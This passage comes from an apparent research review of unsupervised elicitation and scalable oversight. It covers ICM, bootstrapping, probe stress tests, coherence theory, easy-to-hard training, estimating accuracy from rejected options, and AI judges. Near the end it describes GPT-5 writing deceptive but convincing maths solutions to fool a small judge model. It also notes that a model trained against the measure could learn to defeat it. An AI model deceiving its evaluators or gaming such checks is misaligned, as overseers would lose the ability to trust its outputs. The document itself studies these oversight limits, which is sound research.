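| Blog author | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

On Alpaca, ICM beat training on crowd labels by 2.5 points. Each training label came from one person, and each test label was the majority vote of four. The result therefore shows that ICM predicts a small crowd's majority vote better than training on individual members' labels does. This is useful, but it provides little evidence about errors that the whole crowd shares.

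The blog task is better evidence, because its true labels come from what the bloggers said about themselves, not from annotators' opinions. Five annotators with extensive experience in reading and writing were correct about 60% of the time. ICM reached 80% without being given any correct labels, about the same as training on true labels.

ICM's mistakes also seem to do little harm. When the researchers replaced its labels with labels that had the same number of random errors, the model did substantially worse. This is surprising because random errors usually do less damage than patterned ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. Most of ICM's errors may be ones the model would have made anyway.

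They then used a faster version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, a reward model learned from those labels, and the assistant was trained against the reward model. A second assistant was trained the same way on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the two about equally on average. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. An earlier summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that an assistant built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart.

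The results for the reward models are less encouraging. With 5,000 pairs, ICM labels worked slightly better than human labels on Haiku but worse on the stronger Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models did little better than guessing, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. So Sonnet learned something from good human labels that ICM failed to bring out.

#### A preference that the model can't guess

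ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun. Each item paired a poem containing the word "sun" with one that didn't, and the poem with the word always counted as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

The labelling convention in Quora's data is a similar private preference. A model can work out for itself what makes two questions the same in meaning, but not which extra details Quora's annotators chose to ignore. ICM could therefore be right about meaning and still score badly against Quora's labels, and a reader could not tell this from the score alone.

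#### Simpler methods and hidden labels

It is unclear how much of this success depends on ICM. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a few items with random labels in the prompt. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, this alone closed 53–93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Even wrongly labelled examples show the model what kind of question to expect and what form the answer should take.

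They then tried bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as the examples for the next. Bootstrapping with a check for contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap. It also needed much less compute than ICM, which took hours to label 256 items on four powerful chips.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search finished. Knowing when to stop the search would require true labels, as in weak-to-strong training.

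They also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information, because they had built the consistency rule from the true labels. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule required them to receive the same label. A model that can recognize London as a capital can then reject Saint Petersburg too, even if it hasn't learned that city's size. The good result on TruthfulQA was therefore not entirely unsupervised.

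The amount of training data also matters. The original experiments used about 2,000 items. With up to 30,000, training on true labels improved accuracy by about ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained little or nothing and sometimes fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that a large set of true labels teaches the model new things, whereas elicitation can only draw on what it has already learned. They did not test ICM at this size.

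### Stress tests of elicitation

The standard tests are also easy for these methods in other ways. Truth is usually the most prominent difference between the items, half of the labels are "true", and every item has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that lack these advantages. They tested bootstrapping, in place of ICM, which needs more compute, and several kinds of probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), and found that no method did reliably well.

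#### Features more prominent than truth

In one test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and the prompt included a professor's opinion favouring one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually by less than two, presumably because these features are less salient to models than a professor's opinion.

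In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Every method except combining the scores of a group of probes produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity at least about as closely as they matched explicitness.

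In paraphrase detection, an obvious candidate for such a feature is the shared words that led BERT to misclassify pairs in PAWS. An unsupervised method could sort the pairs by shared words and produce labels that are perfectly consistent with one another. Nobody has run these stress tests on PAWS, so this is a guess.

#### Unbalanced data

Canavan and colleagues also asked models to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would score 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 75%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same team, attributes part of the problem to prominent irrelevant features such as length, because the methods did poorly even on balanced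 data.

Imbalance was sometimes harmless. On the maths problems, the researchers were surprised to find that probes trained only on wrong solutions did as well as those trained on a balanced set, or better. Probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse. An annotation team that doesn't know the true labels can't tell which kind of imbalance its data has.

#### Questions with no right answer

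In the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the law should treat gun ownership as a fundamental right. A good method would give right solutions high truth scores, wrong ones low scores, and opinions scores in between, so the maths items would account for nearly all the variation in the scores. If a method treated both kinds of item alike, the maths items would account for 50% of the variation.

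Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, including some that did well on the maths. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. This is a bad sign for datasets with ambiguous items, because a confident label from one of these methods would hide the ambiguity. When twenty annotators split nine to eleven over a paraphrase, their disagreement at least shows that something is unclear.

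### What a theory of coherence can promise

ICM assumes that labels which fit together are likely to be true. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain when this should work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

coherence = log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ given *a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₃ given *a*₁ and *a*₂) + …

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the answers together. ICM's score differs slightly because the model predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

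The most coherent set of answers may not include the most likely answer to each question. In an example from the paper, more people choose mustard than mayonnaise on a burger (35% to 30%), and more choose ketchup than mayonnaise on fries (35% to 30%). But everyone who has mayonnaise on one has it on the other, so the probability of mayonnaise on both is 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries.

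High coherence also means that the answers take few bits to describe, so looking for coherence amounts to looking for a simple explanation. The main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases for methods that fit some true labels and penalise answers that take many bits to describe. This bound is highest when the probabilities come from the model closest to the process that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues take a pretrained language model to be the best available approximation of that process.

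The argument depends mostly on that assumption. A pretrained model approximates what people write, including their misconceptions. If most people who discuss a story have misread it, the misreading may be the more coherent account. The theorem also requires true labels, and the claim that developers can leave them out, as ICM does, is a conjecture supported only by an informal argument. Qiu and colleagues point out that raising a lower limit doesn't make a method better in typical cases.

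They consider the objection that coherence could lead to a conspiracy theory, since such theories can be very consistent. They answer that a pretrained model knows too many facts that contradict them. This is reasonable for beliefs that clash with most of what the model has read, but much less reassuring for small, widespread errors that contradict hardly anything else, such as a common misreading of two nearly identical sentences.

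### Training on the questions people get right

Easy-to-hard generalization uses human labels only where people are reliable. Annotators who can't answer questions about 5,000-word stories under time pressure can still label short paragraphs correctly. Developers train the model on those paragraphs and hope that what it learns carries over to the stories.

Peter Hase and colleagues found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. They note that labels for hard questions tend to cost more and contain more errors, so easy data can be the better choice. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues (2024) applied the idea by training a grader on easier maths problems and using it to supervise a model on harder ones.

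Later results conflict. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites studies in which hard examples gave better results than easy ones, and one in which training on easy examples brought minimal gains. Results also depend on what counts as "harder." In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most training methods helped models solve larger versions of the problems they had trained on, but plain fine-tuning did not. When the same problems appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative.

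Transfer may also depend on telling the model which rule to apply. *MetaLint* (2025) trained a model to find violations of coding rules that are easy to detect, then tested it on harder rules. In one version, the researchers used the same 50,000 examples but replaced the text of each rule with a general request to find problems in the code. That model scored zero on the hard rules. A paraphrase dataset with a written convention might therefore transfer better than one like QQP, whose convention is hard to pin down.

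Canavan and colleagues tested an extreme form of easy-to-hard training. They trained a probe to detect truth using simple comparisons of numbers, then applied it to the difficult datasets. The professor's opinion hurt its performance, and it confused political leaning with accuracy and was overconfident about political opinions. It did have the best result on the computer commands, scoring 87% on a 70-billion-parameter model, because an unbalanced training set couldn't affect it. On an 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 67%. Going from comparing numbers to judging politicians is a much bigger jump than going from a paragraph to a story, so these failures don't show that the smaller jump would fail.

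A more basic difficulty is that easy examples may not distinguish the right rule from a shortcut. If every easy passage states the answer in a single sentence, a model could learn to stop at the first relevant sentence. That shortcut would work on all of those passages but give the wrong answer about Susan's friend. BERT learned a similar shortcut from QQP. Training on PAWS pairs mostly corrected it, but those were hard examples with carefully checked labels.

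Developers also have to know which questions are easy. If they selected the questions on which annotators agree, they would keep many of the errors that annotators share. Making the task easier is safer, for example by cutting the passage down to the paragraph that contains the answer, but whoever cuts it has to know which paragraph that is.

### Asking which answer is wrong

People can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease but not know what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments alone.

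Suppose that each question has *K* options and one right answer, and that the annotator names one of the *K* − 1 wrong options at random. A model that answers correctly never picks the named option. A model that answers wrongly has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the annotator named that one is 1/(*K* − 1). If *A* is the model's accuracy and *r* is how often it picks the named option, then

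*r* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1), so *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *r*

If a model picks the named option on 5% of four-option questions, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%. Yin and colleagues write the formula as *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2), where *K* is the number of options and *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the named option. Here *q* is 95%, so *A* = 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%.

The researchers propose that a computer pick one of the options at random and send it to a specialist in that field, who says whether it is the answer. A "yes" provides an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out a random wrong option. Letting annotators choose the option themselves would bias the estimate. If they always named the most tempting wrong option, and a model with 85% accuracy chose it whenever it made an error, the model would pick the named option 15% of the time and appear to be 55% accurate.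 If they always named an absurd option that no model would pick, every model would appear perfect.

Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one, so the estimate needs more labels. Matching the precision of *n* ordinary labels takes (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) × *n* labels that rule out an option, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. With four options and 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 times as many. The approach is worthwhile if ruling out an option is much cheaper or more reliable than answering the question.

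That could be true of QuALITY's four-option questions, because a reader who has skimmed a story may be able to reject an answer that doesn't fit it. On a yes/no paraphrase item, ruling out "no" is the same as answering "yes", so the method saves nothing.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing benchmarks by generating the rejected options from the known answers. On a set of medical exam questions, GPT-5-nano scored 92.7% against all the reference labels, and estimates from 300 rejected options per run also averaged 92.7%. On the smaller GPQA science test, the average estimate was again close (59.2% against 59.5%), but a single estimate from 120 items had a standard error of over nine points. Combining rejected options with ordinary labels gave steadier results. These experiments confirm the algebra, but they don't show how well annotators would do because no person ruled out any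 of the options.

#### When annotators rule out the right answer

Suppose that a share *e* of the rejected options are actually correct, and that the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model then picks the rejected option either when the annotator rejected the right answer and the model got it right, or when the annotator was correct and the model made that particular mistake.

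*r* = *e* × *A* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1)

Putting this into the original formula gives

estimated accuracy = *A* − *e* × (*K* × *A* − 1)

| Right answers among the rejected options | Estimate, model 85% accurate | Estimate, perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 82.6% | 97% |
| 2% | 80.2% | 94% |
| 5% | 73.0% | 85% |

If annotators reject the right answer 5% of the time, a perfect model's score drops by 15 points, whereas the same error rate in ordinary labels would lower it by five. The original result of 5% could therefore come from an 85% accurate model with faultless annotators, or from a perfect model with annotators who make this mistake 5% of the time.

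Shared errors instead make the estimate too high. Suppose a model and the annotators misread the same 5% of questions, so that the annotators reject the right answer and the model picks some other option. If the model is right on everything else, it never picks a rejected option, so its estimated accuracy is 100% when its true accuracy is 95%.

Yin and colleagues leave noisy and biased rejections for future work. Someone who knew *e* could correct for unrelated mistakes, but finding *e* would again require true labels.

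### AI judges in place of people

Developers can also replace human judges with another model. This costs little and avoids errors from fatigue, but the model may have learned people's mistakes. On Alpaca, a model trained on GPT-4o's labels was about as accurate as one trained on crowd labels (65.2% against 65.5%). Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit how well it can judge helpfulness.

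A weak judge is also easy to fool. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest and "incorrect but convincing" solutions to advanced maths problems, then used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters as the judge. The judge gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions, but the honest ones scored better on a measure of how well it could predict solutions to related problems from one another. That is promising, though GPT-5 was following an instruction to deceive, and a model trained against this measure might learn to defeat it.

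A stronger judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the model it is judging. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often models agree than expected from their accuracy. Two models that each answer 95% of four-option questions correctly, with independent errors, should agree about 90.3% of the time. If they actually agree 95% of the time, that is 4.7 points above the expected level, out of a possible 9.7, which gives a similarity of about 0.48.

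That overlap makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. If the errors were independent, fewer than one in a thousand of the answers these two models agree on would be wrong. If instead they give the same wrong answer on half of the questions each gets wrong, they agree on 95% of questions, and about 2.6% of those shared answers are wrong. A supervisor who checked only the disagreements would then miss half of the first model's mistakes.

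Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. This fits Kohli's finding that nine models were worth only about two independent votes. A developer could look for a judge that makes different mistakes, but measuring how similar the mistakes are requires knowing which answers are right.
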